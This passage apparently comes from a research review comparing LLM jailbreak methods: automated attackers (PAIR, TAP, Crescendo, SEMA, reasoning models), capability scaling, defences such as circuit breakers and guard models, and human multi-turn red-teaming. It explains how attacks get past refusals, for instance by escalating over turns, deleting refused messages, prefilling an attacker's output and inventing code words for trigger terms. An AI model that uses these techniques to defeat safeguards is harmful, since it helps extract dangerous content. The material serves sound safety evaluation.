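PAIR did well on weakly defended models and badly on Llama 2 and the two Claude models. On the AdvBench sample, GCG beat it on Llama 2 by 54% to 10%, the clearest case in these early results of numerical search succeeding where persuasion mostly failed. But GCG managed only 2% on the same model with the JailbreakBench requests, so its scores differed more between the two setups than GCG and PAIR did on the AdvBench sample. The judge may be part of the reason. For JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard because it rarely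 flags harmless replies, but it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks in a sample labelled by three experts.

PAIR's advantage in queries is much clearer. Its successful attacks used an average of 10 prompts on Vicuna, 24 on GPT-4 and 56 on Llama 2. For GCG, Chao and colleagues give 256,000 queries in one comparison and 5,120 in the other, and their headline claim of a more than 250-fold improvement fits the lower number. But PAIR's averages leave out failed attacks. If each of the 96 failures on Llama 2 used all 90 prompts, PAIR used about 2,200 prompts for each of its four successes.

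PAIR's prompts also transferred better to most other models. Of the prompts that had worked on Vicuna, 27% worked on GPT-4 and 25% on Gemini, compared with 4% of GCG's strings on each model. On GPT-3.5, GCG was slightly ahead, at 57% to 52%. Neither attack transferred to Llama 2 or the Claude models more than 1% of the time. Chao and colleagues think readable prompts transfer because they exploit weaknesses that models share after training on similar text.

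### Searching a tree of prompts

PAIR keeps refining whatever prompt it has, even if the idea behind it is poor. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) added a way to abandon poor ideas. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker model writes four variations of each current prompt. A second model, the evaluator, discards any that are no longer requests for the forbidden information before the target model sees them. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers, and the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round, for at most ten rounds. PAIR is the special case of TAP with one variation per prompt and no discarding.

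Mehrotra and colleagues tested both methods on the same AdvBench sample, with Vicuna 13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator. The numbers in brackets are the average number of queries to the target per request, including requests where the attack failed.

| Target model | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 94% (15) | 98% (12) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% (60) | 4% (66) |
| GPT-4 | 60% (40) | 90% (29) |
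| GPT-4o | 78% (40) | 94% (16) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% (55) | 60% (116) |

TAP found more jailbreaks than PAIR on every model tested and usually needed fewer queries, though it needed twice as many on Claude 3 Opus. On Llama 2 it succeeded almost as rarely as PAIR, far below the 54% success rate that Chao and colleagues had measured for GCG.

The attacker model was the same in both columns, so the improvement came from how the search used its prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues tested the two additions separately on GPT-4 Turbo. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests with 23 queries on average. When the attacker model wrote only one variation at a time, success fell to 48%, even though they repeated the attack 40 times and counted any success. Without the check for prompts that drift off topic, TAP reached 72% and needed 55 queries. Such prompts can score well because the target readily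 answers them, and they then take up places among the ten prompts the search keeps. TAP's gains thus come partly from trying several variations of each idea and partly from using GPT-4 to choose which ones to send to the target.

### Escalating over several turns

PAIR and TAP put the whole attack into one message, while Crescendo, described by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, spreads it over a conversation. It starts with a harmless general question on the topic and asks for a little more each time, referring back to what the target model has just written. The researchers suggest that this works because language models follow patterns and give weight to recent text, particularly their own. They compare it to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone who has agreed to a small favour becomes more likely to grant a larger one.

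The attack is also hard to filter because the harmful detail comes from the target model's replies, and the user's messages may contain nothing objectionable. If the target refuses, the attacker deletes the refused message, rewrites it and continues from the same point, so the refusal never becomes part of the conversation.

Russinovich and colleagues first ran Crescendo by hand, with up to four attempts per task. It worked in 69 of 70 combinations of seven chat models and ten tasks, although a separate filter blocked the output in two of them. Some of the tasks were mild, such as a rant about inflation full of swearing. They then automated the method with a language model that writes each new question based on how good the target's last answer was and whether the target refused. On the AdvBench sample, they report that the automated version beat PAIR and three other attacks by 29% to 61%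 on GPT-4 and by 49% to 71% on Gemini Pro.

*PsychoPass* (2026) describes one version of the automated loop, in which a judge rates each reply from 0 to 1 for how fully it meets the forbidden request. The attack succeeds as soon as a reply scores above 0.8 and fails if none does within eight turns. The attacker may go back and rewrite a refused message only twice.

### Training a model to attack

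PAIR, TAP and Crescendo all use an ordinary language model with special instructions, but the attacker can also be trained. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two difficulties in training an attacker for conversations. Every extra turn multiplies the number of ways a conversation can go, and an attacker that adapts to polite deflections may end up on a harmless subject. SEMA therefore has the attacker model write all of its messages in advance, without seeing any replies. In the context of the earlier messages, the last one must ask for the same information as the original request.

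Training has two stages. Safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks, so Feng and colleagues make the model's output begin with the first number of a list, which is usually enough to make it continue. They then fine-tune the model on its own lists, unfiltered, until it produces them without help. The second stage is reinforcement learning. For each request, the attacker model writes a group of plans, and each plan runs against a practice target. GPT-4.1 mini then grades the final reply on three scales from 0 to 1, which combine into a reward:

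R = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail).

Alignment measures whether the reply answers the original request, risk measures how harmful the reply is, and detail measures how specific it is. Training makes plans that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Because alignment multiplies the other two terms, a dangerous and detailed answer to a different question scores zero. Without this term, average success in one test fell from 67.5% to 50.4%. When Feng and colleagues rewarded only the absence of a refusal, the attacker model learned to ask harmless questions, such as how to write algorithms. The target never refused, but no attack succeeded. Zhu and colleagues found the same flaw in GCG's opening phrase.

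The table shows how often each attack succeeded on its first attempt with AdvBench requests. ADV-LLM is a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, and Jailbreak-R1 is a reasoning model trained to write single-message attacks.

| Attack | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 68.1% | 63.7% | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 23.1% | 16.2% | 15.0% | 2.9% |
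| Crescendo | 36.0% | 35.2% | 48.5% | 21.2% |
| SEMA | 79.9% | 77.2% | 83.3% | 36.0% |

Over the first three models, SEMA averages 80.1% and Crescendo 39.9%. The gap is somewhat inflated, partly because Feng and colleagues trained SEMA's attacker on 80% of the AdvBench requests, though the attacker did almost as well on HarmBench, which it had not seen (75.0%, against 40.9% for Crescendo). They also developed Crescendo's conversations against GPT-4.1 mini and replayed them on the other models, which takes away Crescendo's main strength. The fair comparison is on GPT-4.1 mini, where SEMA leads by 83.3% to 48.5%. On GPT-OSS-20B, the open reasoning model that had also resisted GCG, SEMA's lead depends on the requests. With HarmBench requests and the same judge, both attacks succeeded 15.1% of the time.

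SEMA's attacker model never sees the target's replies during an attack, which complicates the idea that attacks work by reading them. It relies on what it learned about targets' responses from many practice conversations in training, rather than on reasoning during the attack. Its attacks also transfer to new targets. Of the AdvBench plans that worked on Llama 3.1 8B, 91.1% also worked on GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 10.0% for ADV-LLM's suffixes.

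### Reasoning models as attackers

SEMA requires training, and PAIR and TAP require elaborate instructions and a search procedure. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) found that a single set of instructions was enough. The researchers told four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) to jailbreak another model and left them to plan and hold a ten-turn conversation. Each attacker tried 70 harmful requests on nine target models. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 graded every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant instructions that a layperson could follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 were also among the targets.

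The reported overall success rate of 97.14% is an ensemble ASR. It means that 68 of the 70 requests received the maximum score at least once across the 36 pairings of four attackers with nine targets, with ten replies in each. It doesn't mean that 97% of conversations ended in a jailbreak. The maximum score was most common in the cybercrime category, where only 7.9% of individual replies received it.

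Results for each target are more informative. They count the requests on which at least one of the four attackers got the maximum score.

| Target model | Requests with maximum harm |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% |
| o4-mini | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.9% |

Random judging errors are unlikely to explain this result, although with 360 replies per request, errors on 1% of replies would be enough to produce the same total. Claude 4 Sonnet gave 2,800 replies, and only two requests reached the maximum. A 1% error rate would have pushed about a third of the requests to the maximum. But Claude 4 Sonnet refused about half the time, and refusals are easy to grade, so errors may be more common on models that refuse less often.

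The attackers differed almost as much as the targets. DeepSeek-R1 got the maximum score from at least one target on 90% of requests and Grok 3 Mini on 87%, but Qwen3 235B did so on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy in its messages to the target, or switched from attempting the jailbreak to trying to prevent it, so the ability to reason is evidently not enough to make a model an effective attacker.

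The study doesn't show how much reasoning contributed. All four attackers were reasoning models, and the only comparison was with sending each request directly, which produced the maximum score on at most 4.3% of requests for any target. An ordinary chat model with the same instructions might have done nearly as well. Flattery appeared in 85% of the attackers' messages, an educational or research purpose in 69% and a hypothetical scenario in 66%. Hagendorff and colleagues note that most of these tactics were already in the instructions and that the models added little of their own.

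### Does a more capable attacker win?

The most direct test of targeted intelligence is to keep the attack the same and vary the ability of the model that carries it out. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They ran PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and PAP, which rewrites requests using human persuasion techniques. They first removed the safety training from 22 open models by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples, so that refusals by the attackers would not distort the results.

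Panfilov and colleagues gave each attack up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked. For each pair, they kept the result of the best of the four attacks. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its exam score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Models with higher scores were also harder to attack. Success declined slowly as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, and quickly once the target's score exceeded it.

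To describe this pattern, Panfilov and colleagues converted all scores to log-odds, logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)). If a is the attacker's exam score and t the target's, both written as fractions, the capability gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t),

and the fitted success rate follows

logit(ASR) = kδ + b.

This gives an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, when success is plotted against the gap. The median of the lines fitted to each target has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. With these values, an attacker that matches its target succeeds on 31% of requests. An attacker with an exam score of 60% succeeds on about 65% of requests against a target that scores 40%, and on about 10% if the scores are reversed.

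The curve for Qwen2.5, a family of open models, also closely matched the results on reasoning models from Google and OpenAI that Panfilov and colleagues had left out of the fit. This is good evidence that the relationship holds beyond the models used to fit it.

They then used the median line to forecast how human attackers would fare, by treating a person as an attacker with an exam score of 89.8%. The formula gives these values:

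| Target's exam score | Predicted human success rate |
|---|---|
| 62% | 89% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 1% |

If the forecast is right, people will find few jailbreaks in models much more capable than they are, and most red-teaming will have to be automated. One reason to doubt it is that the data include no human attackers, so the forecast assumes that a person behaves like a language model with the same exam score and uses one of the same four attacks. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people keep learning and reuse tricks from earlier requests, while their attacker models start afresh on every request. The log-odds are also very sensitive to small differences between exam scores near 100%.

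The target's exam score is also a proxy for its defences, because newer models are usually more capable and their developers have had longer to work on safety training. The data can't fully separate the effects of capability and safety training. Four early models (three sizes of Llama 2, and Llama 3 8B) were far more robust than their scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median line. They suggest that Llama 2's tendency to refuse even harmless requests explains part of this, and that Llama 3 8B may have been trained on attacks. If a weak model with heavy safety training can resist much stronger attackers, capability alone can't explain how well attacks succeed.

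The exam score also doesn't fully measure attacking skill. Average success correlated more strongly with scores in social science subjects, such as psychology, than with scores in science and engineering, though all the correlations were high. Panfilov and colleagues also warn that training a weak model to attack could break the relationship between exam score and success. They considered this a limited problem because earlier trained attackers transferred poorly to new targets. In SEMA, a later paper, a trained attacker with 8 billion parameters did transfer well. It was trained only against a copy of the model it started from, yet it succeeded on 83% of first attempts against GPT-4.1 mini.

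Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two small attackers, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B, and varied the judge, the model that scores the replies. Better judges more reliably picked out the most promising prompt, but the prompts themselves were no better, and the share of requests on which any of the 25 prompts worked hardly changed. This agrees with the early successes that Chao and colleagues saw, and it suggests that PAIR depends more on the attacker's skill at writing prompts than on accurate scores. Stronger attackers might make better use of a good judge.

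The attacker's ability may also explain Crescendo's strong original results. Panfilov and colleagues attribute them to its use of GPT-4, which was then a much more capable attacker than the open models PAIR and TAP used. With equal numbers of queries, Crescendo did worse overall than PAIR and TAP, although it did better on the more robust targets.

### Seventeen attacks and eight defences

Attacks in readable language should be harder to filter, since they contain no gibberish to detect. Chao and colleagues found that a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. On GPT-3.5, however, the same filter cut PAIR's success rate from 51% to 17%. SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters in several copies of the prompt, cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 88% to 39%.

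Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) made a much broader comparison in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, testing 17 attacks on eight models with 160 questions and then adding eight defences. The defences included a perplexity filter, three versions of Llama Guard, and Prompt-Guard, a small classifier for detecting jailbreak prompts. The published version, *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), adds DeepSeek-V3 as a ninth model. It reports that the success rates of PAIR and TAP stayed above 15% with all eight defences active, and attributes this to their diverse and natural prompts.

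The earlier version gives the averages for each attack. Those for GCG and COLD, another gradient attack, cover only the five open models.

| Attack | How it makes prompts | No added defence | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrAttack | Splits the question into fragments and replaces words with synonyms | 62% | 34% |
| TAP | Attacker model with tree search | 64% | 19% |
| PAIR | Attacker model with refinement | 61% | 17% |
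| COLD | Gradient search in continuous space | 45% | 17% |
| GCG | Gradient search over tokens | 57% | 2% |
| AIM | Popular handwritten template | 57% | 0% |
| LAA | Handwritten template plus random search | 85% | 0% |

Before the defences were applied, attacker models had no clear lead over gradient search. On the five open models alone, GCG and TAP both had an average success rate of 57%, and PAIR had 53%. The defences reduced GCG's success rate almost to zero, while PAIR and TAP kept more than a quarter of theirs.

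Natural wording explains only part of this. AIM is ordinary English that tells the model to play an amoral character, yet the defences stopped it every time. Prompt-Guard is particularly good at catching well-known templates and the attacks that start from them. By itself, it cut the success rates of nearly all of these to zero, but TAP still succeeded 59% of the time against it. So a prompt is more likely to succeed if it is new as well as readable. When an attacker model writes a different prompt for each question, there is no fixed template for a classifier to learn.

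COLD searches for prompts with gradients instead of having a language model write them, but its prompts passed the perplexity filter, and it kept the same 17% as PAIR. A fluent gradient attack can apparently survive these filters as well as one written by a language model. The comparison is rough because COLD's average leaves out the closed models.

The 17% may also overstate what PAIR achieved. When Chu and colleagues asked the questions directly, with no added defences, the models answered 41% of them. Many of the questions were mild. Models answered 94% of those about using AI without disclosing it, but only 8% of those about terrorism. A filter that looks for dangerous content could let many of the mild questions through, and a light rewording by PAIR would then count as a successful jailbreak. The comparison doesn't include a success rate for plain questions behind all eight defences,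 so it's unclear how many of PAIR's remaining successes needed an attack.

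## Human red-teamers in multi-turn conversations

By mid-2024, several developers were reporting that standard automated attacks almost never worked on models with their new defences. Nearly all of those attacks send a single message, but chatbot users can send many. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) made the first large comparison between automated attacks and human attacks over multiple turns. Experienced red-teamers attacked four such defences in ordinary conversations, and the paper compared their results with those of six automated attacks.

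### How the comparison worked

Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, a company that runs commercial red-teaming projects. They took 240 requests from HarmBench's test set, leaving out the copyright ones. The targets were four hardened versions of Llama 3 8B:

- **RR**, short for representation rerouting, retrains the model so that its internal activity on harmful text no longer resembles the original model's. The training penalty is max(0, cos(h, h′)), where h and h′ are the activity of the original and the retrained model on the same text. When a reply turns harmful, the model tends to collapse into gibberish. Its developers call this a circuit breaker.
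- **CYGNET**, a closed model from the company Gray Swan AI, also uses circuit breaking. In its chat window, a triggered breaker ends the conversation.
- **LAT**, or latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal activity during training and teaches it to refuse anyway.
- **DERTA** teaches the model to refuse partway through a reply as well as at the start.

None of the four had a perplexity filter or a guard model in front of it.

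Most of the red-teamers had already tested at least three leading language models before release. They saw only the text of the replies but could choose among three settings for how random the replies were. Each person had 30 minutes per request and could send any number of messages. If the first person got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch. If a reviewer then rejected a supposed success, a third person tried, and another reviewer checked the result. Finally, a jailbreak counted only if GPT-4o also classified it as successful, which ruled out between 6% and 12% of the successes that people had approved.

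The automated attacks were GCG, its predecessor AutoPrompt, PAIR, two methods that mutate handwritten jailbreaks (AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer), and Zero-Shot, in which a language model writes prompts without any feedback. All six ran at HarmBench's default settings. GPT-4o screened their results and a person checked every reply it flagged, so the review was somewhat stricter for the human attacks.

| Attack | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET (automated results from its developers) |
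|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teamers | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| All automated attacks combined | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0% |
| GCG | 2.9% | 2.9% | 35.0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 5.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 0.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.8% | 0.0% | 34.2% | – |
| AutoPrompt | 1.2% | 0.0% | 23.8% | – |
| Zero-Shot | 1.7% | 3.8% | 16.2% | – |

The second row is an ensemble ASR, which is the right comparison for the red-teamers because their score also combines up to three people's attempts. The red-teamers' ASR was higher by 43.4 percentage points on RR, 65.4 on LAT and 19.6 on DERTA. No single automated attack exceeded 35% on DERTA, but the attacks together reached 68.3%, so they must have broken largely different requests.

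The human and automated results for CYGNET can't be compared in this way. The 0% success rates for automated attacks come from the paper that introduced the model, and Li and colleagues warn that its developers may have used a different system prompt. The human success rate of 70.4% counts only jailbreaks that came before the circuit breaker triggered. Red-teamers could continue after that point through the API, and including those later successes raises the rate to 77.5%.

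A defence's score against automated attacks was also a poor guide to its robustness against people. RR and LAT looked almost equally robust to the combined automated attacks, but people broke LAT on 75.4% of requests and RR on 51.7%.

Successful attacks took 12.6 minutes on average against DERTA, 13.9 against RR, 16.5 against CYGNET and 17.3 against LAT. These averages leave out failed attempts, and the 30-minute limit caps them. This may be why RR has the second-shortest time even though it was the hardest of the four to break.

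In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tested machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. They turned 43 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity into open questions and put them to an unlearned version of Llama 3 8B. The red-teamers recovered answers to 11 more questions than the six automated attacks combined, a lead of 25.6 percentage points. Few of the red-teamers had relevant scientific training, and they found the 30-minute limit too short, so the researchers removed it and stopped the red-teaming after 240 hours in total, or more than five hours per question.

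The researchers published the successful conversations from all these tests as a dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ). It contains 537 conversations and 2,912 prompts, about five per conversation. They removed the models' replies and anything that export-control law might cover.

### What the red-teamers did

Li and colleagues sort the tactics into seven families. Some red-teamers asked directly for forbidden content. Others asked the model to repeat or expand on a harmful statement, told it what its answer had to contain, or asked for a particular format or style. A large family places the request in an invented context, such as a story, an emergency or a world where everything means its opposite. Obfuscation hides the harmful part behind code words, unusual characters or irrelevant text. The last family, "hidden intention streamline", is a series of harmless-looking questions that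 add up to a harmful one, much like Crescendo. Hidden intention, obfuscation and direct requests worked against all four defences.

The red-teamers' comments on each defence are more revealing than the categories, because they clearly show people adapting their attacks to the model in front of them. Several noticed that particular words made RR produce gibberish and that the conversation couldn't be recovered afterwards. They identified those words by asking innocent questions, then started again and agreed with the model on invented words for the ideas it couldn't discuss. DERTA's refusals were easier to recover from, because a red-teamer could often persuade the model to answer after one. One person who had relied on reversed meanings against CYGNET found LAT almost immune to them and switched to asking for a different tone.

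The red-teamers' comments came from an optional survey, and they don't always agree. On LAT, one red-teamer found fictional framing less useful than usual, while another had a lot of success with it. At least one attack wasn't purely human, since a red-teamer had another chatbot write fake scholarly articles and gave them to CYGNET as evidence.

A search for one fixed string can't do most of what human red-teamers do over several turns. GCG can't ask a harmless question and use the answer, because it has only one message. Its loss doesn't show which word triggered the defence. It could in principle produce an invented word by chance, but the word would be useless until the string also defined it and asked a question using it, and single-token swaps that got only halfway there would probably not lower the loss. PAIR starts a new conversation for each prompt, so it can't build on anything the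 target model has already agreed to.

### Were the automated attacks too weak?

The human red-teamers had advantages besides insight in this comparison. They could use several turns, while each automated attack had only one. Li and colleagues also didn't tune the automated attacks to the defences, and they warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison.

GCG's default objective suits RR particularly badly, because a model can produce the agreeable opening phrase and then fall apart. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, kept most of GCG's search and changed what it searches for. Their version tries to maximize the average harmfulness of the replies a prompt produces:

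Σ p(y | prompt) R(y),

where the sum runs over possible replies y and R(y) is a score from 0 to 1 given by the HarmBench judge. Nobody can add up every possible reply, so the attack works with up to four at each step. These are a fixed starting example, the target's most likely reply, a random one and the most likely harmful reply found so far. It then looks for token changes that increase

Σ (Rᵢ − average R of the other replies) × log p(yᵢ | prompt).

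A reply that is more harmful than the others thus becomes more likely, and a less harmful one becomes less likely.

On 200 HarmBench requests, the new objective raised GCG's success rate from 35% to 73% on ordinary Llama 3 8B and from 2% to 23% on the version with circuit breakers. The rate on the defended model reached 50% when the search started from harmful replies that the undefended model had already given, but that figure covers only requests on which the attack had succeeded against the undefended model, which are presumably easier. All these scores may be somewhat high, since the judge that guided the search also scored the results.

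In another test on undefended Llama 3 8B, Geisler and colleagues chose token changes at random instead of using gradients, and used the new objective only to select among them. This version beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin, so a good part of GCG's weakness comes from how it scores candidates. Still, 23% is less than half of what the red-teamers achieved on RR with a similar set of requests.

Automated attacks come even closer to human success rates when they can use several turns. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo because its code wasn't yet public. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) later ran an automated version against RR in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, with up to ten turns and ten chances to go back after a refusal. A language model wrote the messages, and 54.2% of the attacks succeeded, close to the red-teamers'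 51.7% and far above the 3.8% average that RR's developers had reported for unfamiliar single-message attacks.

The two figures are similar but not directly comparable, because Bullwinkel and colleagues measured success per attack, while the human figure is per request. They used only ten requests, with 20 attacks on each. A language model scored the replies, and it didn't always follow the researchers' definition of success. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that only a person could get past RR.

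### The same attack in one message or several

Bullwinkel and colleagues also looked at why conversations get past circuit breakers. They trained a small classifier to tell from the defended model's internal activity whether it was processing a harmful or a harmless reply. The classifier was right on 99.9% of single-message examples it had not seen. They then took five successful Crescendo conversations that they had carried out by hand, and fed the model the final harmful reply with varying amounts of the preceding conversation. The more of the conversation they included, the less of the reply the classifier marked as harmful. Adding a single earlier exchange usually reduced the marked portion sharply.

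Pasting a whole conversation into one user message hardly changed the classifier's results, and the attack generally still worked. The earlier text seems to matter more than its division into turns. However, the test used only five conversations, and the pasted message includes the target's earlier answers, which an attacker would first have to obtain or write.

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of turns by sending identical content in single-turn and multi-turn formats. Each attack replaced the suspicious words in a harmful request with harmless ones and gave the model a key for decoding them. The single-turn version sent everything at once, while the multi-turn version sent the key piece by piece and the instruction last. The multi-turn attacks followed a fixed script, so the sender never adapted to a reply. The researchers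 labelled the results of 382 attacks by hand, covering eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

The single messages succeeded 21.0% of the time and the conversations 24.1%. Among attacks that the model understood, the rates were 28.7% and 36.1%. The two formats often succeeded on different prompts. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, a third worked only as a single message and none only as a conversation. But Gibbs and colleagues sent each prompt only once in each format, and a model can refuse a prompt one time and answer it the next, so chance probably accounts for some of these differences.

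### Compressing the human conversations

The MHJ dataset let researchers try the same thing with human-written attacks. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) combined only the red-teamer's turns from each conversation into one message, formatted as a bulleted list, a numbered list or a short Python program. They call the method M2S, for multi-turn to single-turn. It cut the average length from about 2,700 tokens to 1,100, mainly by leaving out the target's replies. They counted an attack as successful if its StrongREJECT score was at least 0.25.

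| Target model | Original conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Python program | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |

Ha and colleagues emphasize the last column, where single messages beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 points. That comparison gives the compressed version three tries and the original conversation only one. Individual formats did better than the conversation in six of the twelve cases and worse in six, with an average gain of less than two points. Compression also reduced the share of the most harmful replies, those with a perfect StrongREJECT score, in ten of the twelve cases. On GPT-4o mini, that share fell from 31.7% to between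 15.6% and 22.9%.

Results for guard models are similar. Llama Guard let through 66.1% of the original conversations but 57% to 59% of the compressed messages, depending on the format. The figure for compressed messages rises to 71.0% only if an attacker can try all three formats.

A jailbreak that a person has already worked out over a conversation usually still works when compressed into one message. The red-teamers may still have needed the conversation to develop it, because they found the invented words that worked on RR by watching how it responded to ordinary ones, and the compressed message reuses those words. Li and colleagues report that 91.6% of the successful HarmBench attacks used more than one turn, but nobody asked the same people to try with only one, so we can't tell from this figure how many of those attacks needed the extra turns.

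The original conversations in the table are also replays. The red-teamers wrote their messages in response to the hardened Llama models, and Ha and colleagues sent the same messages to models that answered differently. A live red-teamer would have adjusted to those answers and might well have done better than both versions.

### Evidence that extra turns help

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, reach the opposite conclusion, that more turns help the attacker. They trained language models to write scripted attacks of two to six messages, tested the scripts on several target models, kept those that worked on most of the targets, and retrained the attack-writing models on them. This produced 10,389 attacks for 2,665 requests. The scripted conversations succeeded more often than single-message attacks by ADV-LLM on the same requests, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In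 the categories where single messages did worst, six-turn conversations raised success by up to 44.8%.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of turns, because a different model wrote the single messages. A bigger problem is that the dataset includes only conversations that succeeded on other models, while the single messages apparently weren't filtered this way.

In a smaller experiment without the rival generator, Song and colleagues took 50 new requests from another collection and had their trained models turn each into shorter and longer conversations.

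| Target model | Original single message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Multi-turn conversations worked better on all three models, but going beyond six turns added at most two points and made the attacks less effective on Llama. The wording changed along with the number of turns, so part of the gain probably comes from a trained attacker rewriting the request.

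Song and colleagues also replayed the human conversations from MHJ on GPT-5, which OpenAI released a year after the red-teamers wrote those conversations. Llama Guard judged 8.7% of the replays successful, while GPT-4o mini judged 42.2% successful. Because these rates differ so much, it is unclear how well the old scripts still worked. A replay also can't measure what the same people would have achieved if they had attacked GPT-5 directly.

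### Turns, strategy and search budget

If extra turns were the main source of success, attacks with the same number of exchanges should succeed about equally often. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested five automated multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests in *MT-JailBench*, first with up to 50 exchanges per request and then with at most ten and no restarts. They also tried counting an attack as successful only when three judges agreed. The results below are for Llama 3 8B, the model underneath the defences that the red-teamers attacked.

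| Attack | Up to 50 exchanges, attack's own judge | At most 10 exchanges, attack's own judge | At most 10 exchanges, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-Door | 93.1% | 88.7% | 22.6% |
| Chain of Attack | 83.7% | 62.9% | 34.6% |
| X-Teaming | 76.6% | 45.3% | 39.0% |
| Crescendo | 61.0% | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| ActorBreaker | 52.2% | 25.2% | 18.9% |

The search budget made a large difference to some methods. ActorBreaker, which can switch to a new approach when one fails, had its success rate fall by more than half with the smaller budget, while Crescendo's fell by only three percentage points. The choice of judge mattered even more for Foot-in-the-Door, which dropped from first place to fourth. With both held constant, success rates still ranged from 18.9% to 45.9%, so using multiple turns was not enough to make an attack effective.

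Zhang and colleagues started with Crescendo and replaced one component at a time with its equivalent from another attack. Changing the part that writes the messages lowered success the most. The rules for rewriting refused messages and for deciding when to start again had more moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two best attacks under the strict conditions, both write each message after reading the previous replies, whereas the other three plan their messages in advance. A hybrid of Crescendo's message writer and X-Teaming's rewriting and restart rules beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 target models.

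X-Teaming draws up a list of different attack strategies, while Crescendo follows one general plan and gets its variety from random sampling. After enough runs the two reached similar success rates, though Crescendo got there sooner. Repeated runs can therefore replace a list of strategies if the model writing the messages is good at it.

Reading the replies probably helps, but SEMA beat Crescendo in most tests without reading them. Feng and colleagues judged only the final reply in both single- and multi-turn attacks, so SEMA's longer conversations didn't give the judge extra chances to record a false success. But SEMA had to be trained beforehand, whereas the red-teamers had to work out RR's trigger words as they went along.

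### How much of the lead was human insight?

Splitting a fixed text into turns raised the success rate by about three points in the test by Gibbs and colleagues, and merging the human conversations into one message did not lower it on average. Effects this small can't explain why people beat the automated attacks by 43 points on RR and 65 on LAT. The content of the messages must explain much more of the gap, and on these defences people wrote far better messages than GCG or PAIR did at their default settings.

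On RR, the only defence with a rough comparison, a language model running Crescendo did about as well as the red-teamers, so the messages did not necessarily have to come from people. Zhang and colleagues' results support the idea that the skill of whoever writes the messages matters more than the number of turns, but they are not conclusive because the study tested neither people nor single-message attacks.

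The evidence that these attacks succeed because of something specifically human is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they succeed because of targeted intelligence. The evidence for a human contribution is mainly the red-teamers' accounts of diagnosing each defence and adapting their tactics to it, and no experiment here measured how many of their successes depended on that. Testing it would require giving people and a capable attacker model the same requests, interface, and limits on time and messages.

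## Attacks that combine search with human or model judgement

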